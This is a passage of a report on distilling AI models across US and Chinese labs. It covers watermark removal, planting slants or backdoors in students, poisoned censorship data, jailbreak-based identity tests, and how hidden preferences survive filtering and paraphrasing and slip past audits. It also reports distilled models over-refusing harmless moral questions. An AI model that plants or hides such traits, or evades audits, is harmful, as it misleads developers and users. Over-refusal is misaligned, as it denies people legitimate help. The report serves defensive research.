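A distiller who expects a watermark can try to remove it. Leyi Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that targeted paraphrasing of the training text eliminated the inherited watermark, and so did correcting the student's token scores as it generates text.

The American companies' published evidence mostly concerns who collected text rather than which models were trained on it, so proof of training would help them. A mark found in one of Alibaba's Qwen models would support Anthropic's claim that Alibaba trained it on Claude's answers. But the same mark could have come from web pages that quote Claude. DeepSeek gave a similar explanation for its exposure to OpenAI's text. An owner could address this by using a separate key for suspected accounts, so that their mark would rarely appear elsewhere.

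A fingerprint is a more specific mark. The owner has the teacher answer an unusual question in a distinctive way, and later asks the suspected student the same question. A fingerprint works like a backdoor and has similar limits. The distiller chooses the questions, so the owner can plant a fingerprint only in the answers to those questions. A few marked answers may not be enough for the student to learn the fingerprint, just as a small number of triggered examples was not enough for one of the students that Sumit and colleagues tested.

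### Steering the student

The alterations that Help Net Security lists would make a student weaker or less consistent, but none would give it a particular opinion, loyalty or backdoor. The advisory is therefore not evidence that American agencies or companies plant behavior in Chinese models. It doesn't rule this out either, since anyone who did it would have good reason to keep it secret.

Planting a political slant would also conflict with the US government's stated wishes. In his April memo, Michael Kratsios of the White House complained that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", Axios reported. An American company that slanted its answers to distillers would help produce the kind of model he warned about.

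However, methods for steering a student already exist. Savani and colleagues note that the owner can choose almost any measure of the student's behavior in step 1 and can try to raise or lower it. In principle, an owner could measure how unlikely the proxy is to favor a certain country, then pick tokens that make favoring that country more likely. Savani and colleagues tested the method only on math, so it is unknown how well it would work for opinions.

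More simply, the company could add a hidden system prompt to requests from suspected accounts, much like how Draganov and colleagues gave their teachers preferences. But a company that supplies only a small part of a distiller's data would have much less influence than those teachers had, and nobody has shown that a student would act on such a preference when given a task.

Reinforcement learning might be less effective at removing a planted opinion than at repairing a damaged skill. In the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, it rewarded correct answers to math problems, which directly counters bad math but would not directly penalize favoring one country over another. The teacher's owner might therefore find it easier to give a student a lasting opinion than a lasting weakness in math, though no experiment has compared the two.

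Planting a backdoor would be harder through a commercial interface, where the distiller writes the prompts, than through an open-weight model. But the publisher of an open-weight model cannot target one distiller without giving everyone else the same model.

### Who else gets the altered answers

A company that wants to alter only the answers distillers receive has to identify the distillers first. The agencies suggest looking for accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. SecureWorld notes that a company using these signs can mistake a large business customer or a benchmarking project for a distiller.

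Even a small error rate would affect many people. Suppose a service has ten million accounts and 25,000 of them belong to distillers, about the number that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June. A detector that caught every distiller but also flagged one in 200 of the other accounts would flag about 50,000 honest customers' accounts, twice as many as the distillers have, and none of those customers would be told. SecureWorld adds that heavy users may wonder whether their own answers have been downgraded, now that the agencies have published the recommendation.

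Some customers who look like distillers have permission to distill. The Frontier Model Forum mentions authorized distillation to adapt models to specialized fields such as the life sciences. If a company altered its answers to these customers by mistake, the errors could end up in tools that researchers rely on.

Detection can also come too late. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a recently identified attempt to extract the company's models' protected reasoning. The first known activity was in early July. Any text the operators collected before OpenAI noticed them would have come from an unaltered model.

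Distillers can also avoid the owner's scrutiny. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign actors have been buying logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. The owner cannot spoil those answers without spoiling them for the people who asked the questions.

Anything an American company planted in a future Qwen model could also reach the national models built on it, and could even return to the United States. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Nobody has alleged that Kimi K2.5 learned from altered answers, but an American company that altered its answers to Moonshot would risk affecting other American companies' models.

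China has rejected the distillation allegations and, according to Tom's Hardware, promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI. That threat is about American restrictions, not poisoned answers. Beijing would find it awkward to complain about poisoned answers while denying that Chinese firms collect them.

In August 2025, the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that false text in training data can distort a model's answers. It cited research in which making 0.01 percent of the training text false increased harmful output by 11.2 percent. In a dataset of 800,000 equally long examples, that share is 80 examples. The warning concerned false text, which a checker can compare with the facts, but the agencies want American companies to alter answers in ways that can leave every statement correct.

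## Traits found in models already distilled from foreign teachers

Researchers studying released models can rarely choose the teacher or train a control student, as they can in a laboratory. The Chinese firms accused of distilling Claude and GPT have not published their training data, so outsiders look for signs of a foreign teacher in what the models write, such as the wrong name for themselves, a familiar style, a political position or a missing refusal. The six models DeepSeek distilled from R1 offer firmer evidence, because the company published them along with R1 and named the models it started from.

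### Models that give the wrong name

After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models for this kind of error. They started with 50 prompts about a model's identity and used a jailbreaking program, which repeatedly rewrites prompts to get a model to drop its trained behavior. Their strict score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model.

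DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max both scored 25 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers. But DeepSeek-V3's score fell to 7 percent under a stricter count that excluded prompts containing identity-related words, so those prompts may have suggested many of the wrong names.

The strict scores of base models and their chat versions also make it hard to dismiss web pages as the source of the names:

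| Model | Base model | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

The larger Llama base model scored higher than DeepSeek-V3, though Meta is not among the firms accused of distilling GPT. Lee and colleagues interpret the high scores as a sign that base models are more heavily distilled. A simpler reading is that base models haven't yet been trained to give their own names, so they continue the text with a name they have often seen. A low score, as with the chat versions of Qwen, doesn't rule out distillation, because later training can remove the wrong name without removing anything else the model learned from the same text.

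Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the open-weight Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. The mentions of Claude are harder to attribute to web text. Anthropic had released the model only three months before this version of Qwen-Max, so the web probably contained far less text from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from ChatGPT.

Later tests cover more models but leave the same ambiguity. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from another developer, most often OpenAI. They included models from Mistral in France and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, so the error is not limited to Chinese firms' models. Another came from TNG, a German company known for merging DeepSeek's weights into new models. Such a model could call itself DeepSeek without any distillation. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI" as its developer, which suggests that some wrong names are made up.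 In *STEMMA* (2026), a later test of the same kind, most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies' chatbots are also widely quoted online, so the models could have learned the names through distillation or from web text.

### Similar answers and writing style

Lee and colleagues also had an AI judge rate how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, only slightly higher than the two Chinese models.

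To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. On one set of questions, its similarity score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. This is a weak check, because training on the test material would make a model more similar anyway. Two models can also answer alike because their developers have the same idea of a good answer.

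Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test in *Frontier models need only one text*. They had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked frontier models to name the author of each text without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98 percent or more of the texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. But they attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most of those by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and MiniMax's M3 to GPT.

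Fable 5.2 recognized 93 percent of texts by Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot's and 77 percent of those by K2.6, but hardly any by K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, during the period covered by Anthropic's September accusations against the company.

However, Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, so it may have named a familiar company because it had never seen K3. Desai and colleagues tested this by examining the reasons the judging models gave. For most open-weight models whose texts they attributed to Claude, the judges cited few of Claude's distinctive habits, which suggests they were guessing. Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed about nine in ten texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude with similarly little evidence. In texts by K3 and GLM-5.3, they found far more of Claude's habits, including its dry wit. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shift. The resemblance is therefore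 probably real, though K3 could also have acquired some of it from text by Claude on the web.

A student model's writing style is a poor guide to how much it learned from each teacher, or to what else it learned. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba had over six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, yet Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max writes more like GPT than Claude. Alibaba may have used Claude mainly for reasoning and code, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say it also distilled GPT-5.

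Preferences can pass between different base models through ordinary answers, but a similar style doesn't show that any did here.

### Political refusals in R1's students

DeepSeek trained the students it distilled from R1 on text alone, and none shares R1's base model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested whether these students kept R1's political censorship. They collected 10,030 English questions on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen protests, keeping only those that R1 censored and that three American models did not treat as unsafe. R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favorable to China in 97.3 percent of cases, and refused outright in the rest.

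The six students censored between 0.15 and 0.30 percent of these 10,030 questions, and the Llama 70B student had the lowest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, censored 13.4 percent. By this measure, almost none of R1's censorship survived distillation.

Two other tests of the Llama 70B student suggest the opposite. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) wrote the start of a model's answer so that the model would continue it with a list of sensitive topics. They then had the model write and answer six requests about each topic. The student refused topics involving Taiwan, human rights, protests and the COVID-19 pandemic, but Llama-3.3-70B, the model it was built from, would discuss all of them. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, on a retrained version of the student, gives the original student a score of 80.53 for "China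 Censorship". The underlying test has more than 1,000 examples in several languages, according to Perplexity's *R1 1776*.

| Test | Questions | What counted as censorship | Result for the Llama 70B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | 10,030 English questions that R1 censored | A refusal or stock answer | 0.15% |
| Rager and colleagues | Six requests on each topic the student listed | Refusing at least half the requests | Refused many topics that Llama answered |
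| Perplexity | Over 1,000 multilingual examples | An evasive or overly sanitized answer | 80.53 |

Perplexity's wider definition explains part of the gap. The company also had a commercial reason to show a large problem, since it was presenting its own version as the solution. But Rager and colleagues counted refusals, which Naseh and colleagues would have counted too, so their results may differ because of the setup. In Rager and colleagues' test, the student skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of refusals, so software that makes it reason first might produce fewer refusals. Neither group tested this explanation on the student, and the conflict remains unresolved.

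The Llama student is the best test of inheritance, because a Qwen student could have acquired Chinese official positions from Alibaba's own training. That risk seems small for this kind of refusal, since Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions. Meta's original Llama discussed the topics that the student refused, so those refusals probably came from DeepSeek's training data. Rager and colleagues warn that their method cannot show whether a developer trained a refusal on purpose or the model generalized it from other data.

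Naseh and colleagues think DeepSeek's distillation data may have contained some censored answers. This is plausible because DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists factual questions among the roughly 200,000 non-reasoning examples. When asked a question that mentioned Tiananmen Square, one student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, then refused in the same words R1 uses.

A few censored answers in the training data can be enough to make a student model censor. Naseh and colleagues added censored answers about Taiwan to a distillation set of 1,000 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on it. With 30 added answers, the student censored 95.5 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82 percent, or 98.5 percent if all ten contained the same refusal sentence. The censorship also spread to other political topics, while math and science scores barely fell. A distiller who checked only benchmark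 scores would have missed the change, though a search of the data for "Taiwan" would have revealed the added answers.

The experiment doesn't show that 30 answers would have the same effect in a large dataset. They made up about 3 percent of the data here, but would make up 0.004 percent of the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's students.

### American values in Chinese models

If Chinese firms distilled American models, their own models might have acquired American views. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models to two surveys about morality and values with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly.

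We would expect this from distillation, but also from training on a web full of English text. The comparison has no control student, such as a Chinese model trained on the same web pages with all American chatbot output removed, so it cannot separate the teacher's influence from the base model's.

Chinese models can still follow the official line on subjects that matter to Beijing. NIST, the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. Both results can be true because a developer can train a model to give approved answers about Taiwan without changing its general views on family or fairness. If DeepSeek did distill American models, either their text did not contain enough to prevent this or DeepSeek's own training overrode it. The "censorship-safe" answers that DeepSeek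 allegedly requested from Claude may also have contributed.

### Lost safeguards

A student can fail to learn the teacher's refusals, as Anthropic expects, and can also lose refusals that its starting model already had. R1's students provide evidence of both.

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with the models they were built from. The average score for recognizing risky content fell from 76.17 percent before distillation to 74.00 percent after it. The paper's averages for R1 and the six students combined imply that R1 scored about 71 percent, so the students could have declined because they imitated a weaker teacher.

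That explanation does not fit two other measures, both of which rose when the researchers gave the models extra safety training. R1 scored about 68 and 67 percent on these, the starting models 61 and 56 percent, and the students 59 and 51 percent. The students were therefore less safe on these measures than the models they started from, even though R1 was safer. On a fourth measure, where lower is apparently better, the students improved from 5.58 to 3.13 percent.

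Distillation also had mixed effects in other tests. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled R1 model lost some of its original safety in every test. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models were too cautious with harmless moral questions, refusing 32 percent of them, compared with 0.52 percent for ordinary chat models. But they were more careful in one privacy test, leaking information in about 5 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for the chat models.

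Harmless training data can weaken a student's refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on benign tasks made students from several model families more likely to comply with harmful requests. The template, the fixed text placed around each prompt, made the effect stronger. The researchers trained all the students with LoRA, but they expect refusals to weaken somewhat when a developer trains all the weights. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect in medical models that learned only from a teacher's safe answers, none of which were refusals.

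Government tests of the accused firms' main models show large gaps, but they do not show whether distillation caused them. NIST found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Distillation may have failed to transfer the alleged teachers' refusals, or DeepSeek may have done less safety training of its own. Determining which would require comparing R1-0528 with a version trained without the foreign models' text.

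The joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), has a similar limit. It reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits or carry out simulated attacks. But the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the evaluation does not compare the models' refusals.

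Differences among Chinese models suggest that a student's safeguards also depend on its developer. NIST (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, though the American agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation as well. If the accusation is true, distillation from American models doesn't leave every student with equally weak safeguards.

### Whether any of these traits was hidden

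Most of these traits were visible in the teachers' text. R1's answers to questions about Taiwan contain its position, Claude's habits appear in its prose, and chatbots' replies include their own names. A student trained on such text can learn these traits by ordinary imitation. A lost safeguard is an inherited trait only if the student is copying a teacher that also lacks it.

The Llama student's political refusals would count as subliminal learning if DeepSeek's training text had no meaningful connection to politics. Outsiders cannot check this because DeepSeek has not published its 800,000 examples. But the data included general factual questions, so the student more likely learned the refusals through ordinary imitation.

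A trait that the teacher shows openly can still go unnoticed in the student. Rager and colleagues tested Perplexity's retrained version of the Llama student and found that it refused ten groups of topics when compressed to 8 bits per weight, but none of them when uncompressed. The refusals were not hidden in R1, but Perplexity missed them in the student because it evaluated the uncompressed version and served customers the compressed one. It had fixed the problem by April 2025.

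None of these studies was designed to trace a hidden trait in a released model to a foreign teacher, and none does. Researchers would need the training text, to check that the trait does not appear in it, and a control student with the same base model. K2 Think would be a better subject than the accused Chinese models, because its Qwen base model and its teacher's worked solutions are public. Researchers could train a control student on another teacher's solutions to the same problems, then compare how the two students answer questions about politics.

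## Cleaning the training data and checking the student

A state that wants a foreign model's skills without its other traits can clean the teacher's answers before training on them and examine the student afterward. In experiments with hidden preferences, cleaning has usually weakened the preferences that reach the student but not removed them. Earlier research gave more reason for optimism because it used distillation itself as the cleaning method.

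### Distillation as a way to clean a model

In 2020 Kota Yoshida and Takeshi Fujino used distillation to disable backdoors in image classifiers. They assumed a defender who has a suspect classifier and some clean, unlabeled images. The defender uses the suspect classifier to label these images, then trains a new network on them. None of the images contains the trigger, so the new network isn't trained on the misbehavior. The defender then trains it further on the original data, leaving out any images on which the two networks disagree in a suspicious way. The final network was about as accurate as a normal one when the clean images amounted to more than 13 percent of the training data.

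A year later, Yige Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a backdoored network on clean images, then used the copy as a teacher to correct the original. With 5 percent of the clean training data, they largely erased six kinds of backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) extends the idea to the capabilities of language models. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability from a model, but a little fine-tuning often brings the capability back. The researchers suppressed Korean in a small model that also knew English, and multiplication and division in another that could also add and subtract. They then trained students with random initial weights to match the suppressed models' outputs. The students kept the wanted abilities, and the unwanted ones were much harder to restore. A version that needed less compute started each student from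 a partly randomized copy of the suppressed model. These students resisted relearning as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted material, and took 60 to 80 percent as much compute to train.

None of this covers a state that trains on a foreign teacher's answers without knowing what is wrong with the teacher. In the image experiments, the defender supplied clean pictures and the suspect model added only labels. A chatbot writes the whole answer, so a hidden trait can affect any part of it. In the unlearning experiments, the researchers knew which capability they wanted to remove and suppressed it before distilling. A state could do the same with an open-weight teacher if it had already identified the unwanted trait, such as R1's political refusals. But the students in the unlearning study trained for as many steps as pretraining had taken, which takes far more compute than fine-tuning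 on 800,000 answers.

### Filtering the answers

Draganov and colleagues tested whether a laboratory could clean the training data used in their experiments with Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The student models learned from text, and most were built on a different base model from their teacher.

One filter removed answers containing words that were unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The other used an AI judge, which read up to 1,000 examples, described any apparent hidden purpose, and then checked every answer against that description. Each filter also had an informed version. The informed word filter's reference dataset consisted of clean answers to the same kind of prompts, and the informed judge received a description of the target and the method.

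| Filter | Share of affected answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 4.1–5.1% |
| Word frequencies, informed | 4.3–5.4% |
| AI judge | 0.1–1.2% |
| AI judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% |

The uninformed filters flagged clean answers at similar or higher rates, 3.6 percent for the word filter and 7.8 percent for the judge, so something other than the preference, such as code formatting, triggered most of their flags. Both filters work against cruder tampering, since they found every affected example in a dataset with a conspicuous planted word.

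Even so, the informed judge seems to have helped a little. Across four students and four targets, students named the target in 47.7 percent of answers after this filtering, compared with 55.7 percent when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data. The rate was lower in 14 of the 16 student-target pairs. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that a small share of the answers contains recognizable clues.

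A stronger filter would have to learn to recognize affected answers. Draganov and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to sort answers into five classes, one for each target and one for clean data. The classifier was right 30 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They discarded every answer it did not label clean and trained GPT-4.1 mini on the rest. The preference for Stalin disappeared, down from 59 percent. The preference for Catholicism fell from 66 to 34 percent and for Reagan from 78 to 56 percent, while the preference for the United Kingdom stayed at 36 percent.

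Stalin was also the target the classifier recognized best, so a more accurate classifier might remove other preferences too. But the researchers had to train their classifier on thousands of answers labeled with the right target. A state that suspects a foreign model of some unknown leaning has no such examples.

### Paraphrasing

Another model can paraphrase every answer to try to remove the teacher's habits while keeping the meaning. Draganov and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1-mini, using Gemma-3-12B as the teacher. The table shows how often the students named the target, first with a random tenth of the data removed and then with all the answers paraphrased.

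| Student | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 44% | 80% → 60% | 33% → 8% | 50% → 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% → 32% | 78% → 24% | 59% → 22% | 36% → 52% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 58% → 46% | 98% → 70% | 18% → 8% | 48% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 64% → 40% | 72% → 46% | 35% → 27% | 32% → 22% |

These reductions are larger than the researchers' word "marginal" suggests. The rate fell in 15 of 16 cases, and if paraphrasing had no effect, 15 or more falls would occur by chance about once in 4,000 tries. The average rate dropped by about a third, from 55.7 to 35.9 percent. The rate in each case comes from roughly 50 questions and one training run, so a ten-point change in a single case may be due to chance, but the fall for Reagan from 78 to 24 percent is too large to dismiss.

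The word "marginal" more fairly describes the protection that paraphrasing gives. Students trained on clean data named the targets in 0.25 percent of answers. Compared with that baseline, paraphrasing left most of the preference in place, so a state that needs a neutral model could not rely on it.

The rewritten answers suggest that so much survives because paraphrasing replaces the teacher's words but keeps its choice of what to mention. When the teacher listed three things people forget to bring to a party, the paraphrase changed "bin liners" to "trash bags" but kept all three items. Many answers were also too short to change much. For example, "Charlotte Bronte" became "By Charlotte Bronte." It is hard to guess whether paraphrasing would work better on longer answers, which would give the rewriter more to change but also contain more of the teacher's choices.

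If a government has a second foreign model paraphrase its distilled text, that model becomes a teacher as well. Using a domestic model avoids this, but if that model is weaker, it may introduce errors into the code and mathematics that the state wanted.

### Several teachers and other sources

A laboratory might train a student on answers from several teachers in the hope that their leanings cancel out. Draganov and colleagues tested the worst case, in which two teachers share a leaning. They prompted Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1 to favor the same target, then trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers drawn half from each.

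| Target | Gemma-3-12B alone | GPT-4.1 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 46% | 62% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 76% | 42% | 22% |
| Catholicism | 66% | 20% | 44% |

The shared leaning survived in all three cases, though for Reagan it was weaker than with either teacher alone. Perhaps the two models express admiration for Reagan differently, so the student was trained on half as many examples of each style. This is only a guess, because there was one training run per target.

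When only one teacher has the leaning, clean answers from other sources dilute it, and narrow questions pass on less of it than open-ended ones. Training on five thousand answers to very open-ended prompts made the student name Catholicism more than half the time, while the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts made it do so less than 20 percent of the time. A state could therefore use the suspect teacher for narrow questions and take stories, advice and opinions from a source it trusts more.

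Dilution would reduce the risk, but it would not make the narrow answers harmless. The preference became significantly stronger when the researchers combined the teacher's open-ended answers with its narrow ones than when they combined the open-ended answers with clean ones. Dilution also requires a lot of text that the state can trust, and a state with enough of it would have less need for a foreign teacher. Dilution may not work at all against triggered backdoors.

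Choosing a different base model for the student mostly blocks preferences hidden in number lists, but not those in ordinary answers.

Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss stops most of the transfer through numbers, as Amjith and colleagues note, but finding those tokens requires comparing teachers with different preferences. A customer who receives only text from a closed model cannot make that comparison, and even someone with the teacher's weights would need to know which preferences to compare.

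### Training that holds the student back

A developer might also use regularization to try to keep the student close to its starting point while it learns. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities. The idea is that a student that changes little overall should also change little in its opinions.

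Feng and colleagues found that regularization can instead strengthen a hidden trait, with both ordinary answers and the number lists described earlier. When they trained Gemma-3-4B on the Catholicism data with LoRA at rank 256, a weight penalty raised the preference to about the level of a rank-8 student trained without the penalty. When they trained all the weights, the penalty raised it only slightly.

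They also varied a penalty on changes to output probabilities in experiments where the student learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. With one public collection of such pairs, raising the penalty from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the student's preference for owls at every LoRA rank they tested and when they trained all the weights. At 0.02, the student hardly picked up the preference. This student had the same base model as the teacher that selected the pairs.

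This evidence shows that gentler training is not necessarily safer. It does not settle whether such a penalty helps when a student trains directly on the teacher's answers, because Feng and colleagues used weight penalties in those experiments.

Liu and colleagues propose a narrower restriction. They measure the direction in which a trait moves the student and limit the student's drift only along that direction, so it can still learn everything else. But the developer has to know the trait to find its direction.

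The same data can have almost no effect under one training method and a strong effect under another, so Feng and colleagues recommend that data audits take the planned training into account. A dataset that passed a test with one student may not be safe for the next.

### Questioning the student

Checks on a finished student differ in what the tester needs to have and to know:

| Check | What the tester needs | Prior knowledge of the trait | With a trigger |
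|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | The student | The topic, unless the questions are general | Unreliable |
| Automated audit | The student and an AI auditor | None | Unreliable |
| Text optimization | The training data and a model's weights | None | Barely tested |
| Weight lens | Weights before and after training | A word list that includes it | Not tested |

Draganov and colleagues asked students of a Reagan-loving teacher general questions, such as "What's your favorite thing?" and who or what they were loyal to. An AI judge then decided whether something was off. It flagged all four students in every evaluation, but it also flagged a clean Gemma-3 model in 30 percent of evaluations.

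With that false alarm rate, a ministry that examined ten models, one of them affected, would expect to flag that one and almost three others. The judge's explanations never mentioned Reagan for two of the four students, and mentioned him in at most 40 percent of evaluations for the other two. The ministry would therefore often learn that a model was behaving strangely without learning whom it favored.

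A tester who controls the student can also write the beginning of its answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the student continue. With this method, the judge flagged the OLMo student every time and correctly recognized that someone had steered its opinions. It flagged the Gemma student in 60 percent of cases and the clean model in 40 percent.

Automated audits, in which one AI model questions another, did not reliably detect these preferences. Neither the audits nor direct questions reliably revealed preferences that depended on a trigger.

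Asking a student model about its dislikes can reveal a trait that questions about its favorites miss. After training on a Stalin-loving teacher's answers, GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its favorite leader only 16 percent of the time. But it never named him as its least favorite, while the student trained on clean answers did so 36 percent of the time. A tester looking for sympathy toward a foreign government should therefore also check whether the student has stopped criticizing it.

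Scores on ordinary benchmarks also hinted at the hidden trait. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56 percent after training on clean answers from Gemma-3-12B, but only 23 to 36 percent after training on answers the same teacher gave when it favored one of the targets. Perhaps a teacher gives worse answers when told to express its love for something in every reply. A lower score is a useful hint only to someone who has a clean student for comparison, and it may not appear in other cases. The losses were mostly smaller when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, and the Taiwan censorship that Naseh and colleagues added to a student barely affected its math and science scores.

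Feng and colleagues describe a more sensitive measurement for developers who can read the student's probabilities. They give the student the beginning of a sentence, such as "My favorite animal is the", and record the probability that the next token is the target. This probability can rise before the student names the target in an answer. But the tester has to choose which names to measure, and the probability of a related name may rise more. When Amjith and colleagues compared students with their base model in this way, the right trait gained the most probability among 30 options for only 5 of 30 students. In students of an eagle-loving teacher, for example, "hawk" gained more than "eagle".

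### Recovering the trait from the data

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts look for the system prompt that best explains the teacher's text. If a teacher wrote its replies under a hidden prompt s\*, the average loss of the same model under another prompt s is

L(s) = H + average of KL( p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

H is the uncertainty in the teacher's output, which doesn't depend on s. The second term is never negative and is zero when s is the hidden prompt. The prompt that best predicts the data should therefore be the one that produced it. For number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love an animal, the average loss was 0.410 with the true prompt and 0.516 with Qwen's standard prompt.

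Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the researchers developed a search called SALVE:

1. They replace the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tune these until the model predicts the data as well as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.
2. They ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
3. They build the final prompt one sentence at a time. In each round they score 64 candidates on 256 training examples and keep the best four.

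SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the method it builds on and none for seven other search methods. It also identified the animal from number lists that hardly changed the student, including some written by Llama models. A trait can therefore be present in the data even if one student doesn't pick it up, and a different training method might still pass it on. When the researchers mixed in unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same point as the student's preference for it began to rise.

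In all these tests, the same model wrote and read the numbers. A state that distills Claude has to use its own model as the reader. The closest evidence comes from datasets in which OLMo-2-1B had selected existing replies that promoted either flattery or malice, which four unrelated models then read. For almost all the models tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which an AI auditor could usually identify the trait. Some of these prompts also contained invented details, including a warning about carbohydrates.

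The method also suits a foreign model less well because the model's leanings come from training, not from a hidden prompt. SALVE became much less reliable when Hu, Koyejo and Potts used a steering vector to give teachers their preference. In about a third of those runs, it found a prompt that named the animal but chose another that fit the text better. Many features of a real distillation dataset, such as its format and tone, are more prominent than a faint political leaning, and the best-fitting prompt might describe only those.

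The researchers report early success in detecting fine-tuning attacks written in a cipher. Such attacks fill the data with unusual text, but a backdoor whose trigger never appears there may leave almost nothing for a prompt to explain.

### Reading the trait from the weights

Amjith and colleagues identify a trait from the change in the student's weights, without using the training data. For each word w in a list, they find the direction τ that represents it in the base model's activations. They then measure how strongly the LoRA update ΔW pushes activations along that direction, summed over the updated weight matrices m:

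s(w) = Σₘ ‖ τᵀ ΔWₘ ‖²

Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0), "dog" has the direction (0, 1), and the update is a single matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 1). The score is 3² + 1² = 10 for "cat" and 0² + 1² = 1 for "dog", so the update mostly affects whatever the model associates with cats.

They tried this weight lens on 30 students that had learned a preference for an animal or color from 100,000 number lists. The students shared the base model Qwen3-VL-8B with their teachers and saw only text. Out of 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the right one first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. In the six misses, it ranked a related word first, with "kitten" instead of "cat" and, for one student, "turquoise" instead of "teal".

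Some word always ranks first, even if the student has no hidden trait, so a high-ranking word proves little without a comparison. The researchers therefore compared each student's scores with those of ten students trained on neutral numbers. This separated affected from neutral students almost perfectly.

A laboratory that distills a foreign model teaches its student far more than number lists. The change in weights would reflect everything the student learned, and words related to code or mathematics might rank above a politician's name. Control students trained on another teacher's answers to the same prompts could help separate a hidden trait from the rest of what the student learned, though Amjith and colleagues did not test this. They also worked only with LoRA. A developer that trains all the weights can still subtract the old weights from the new ones, but the result may be harder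 to interpret.

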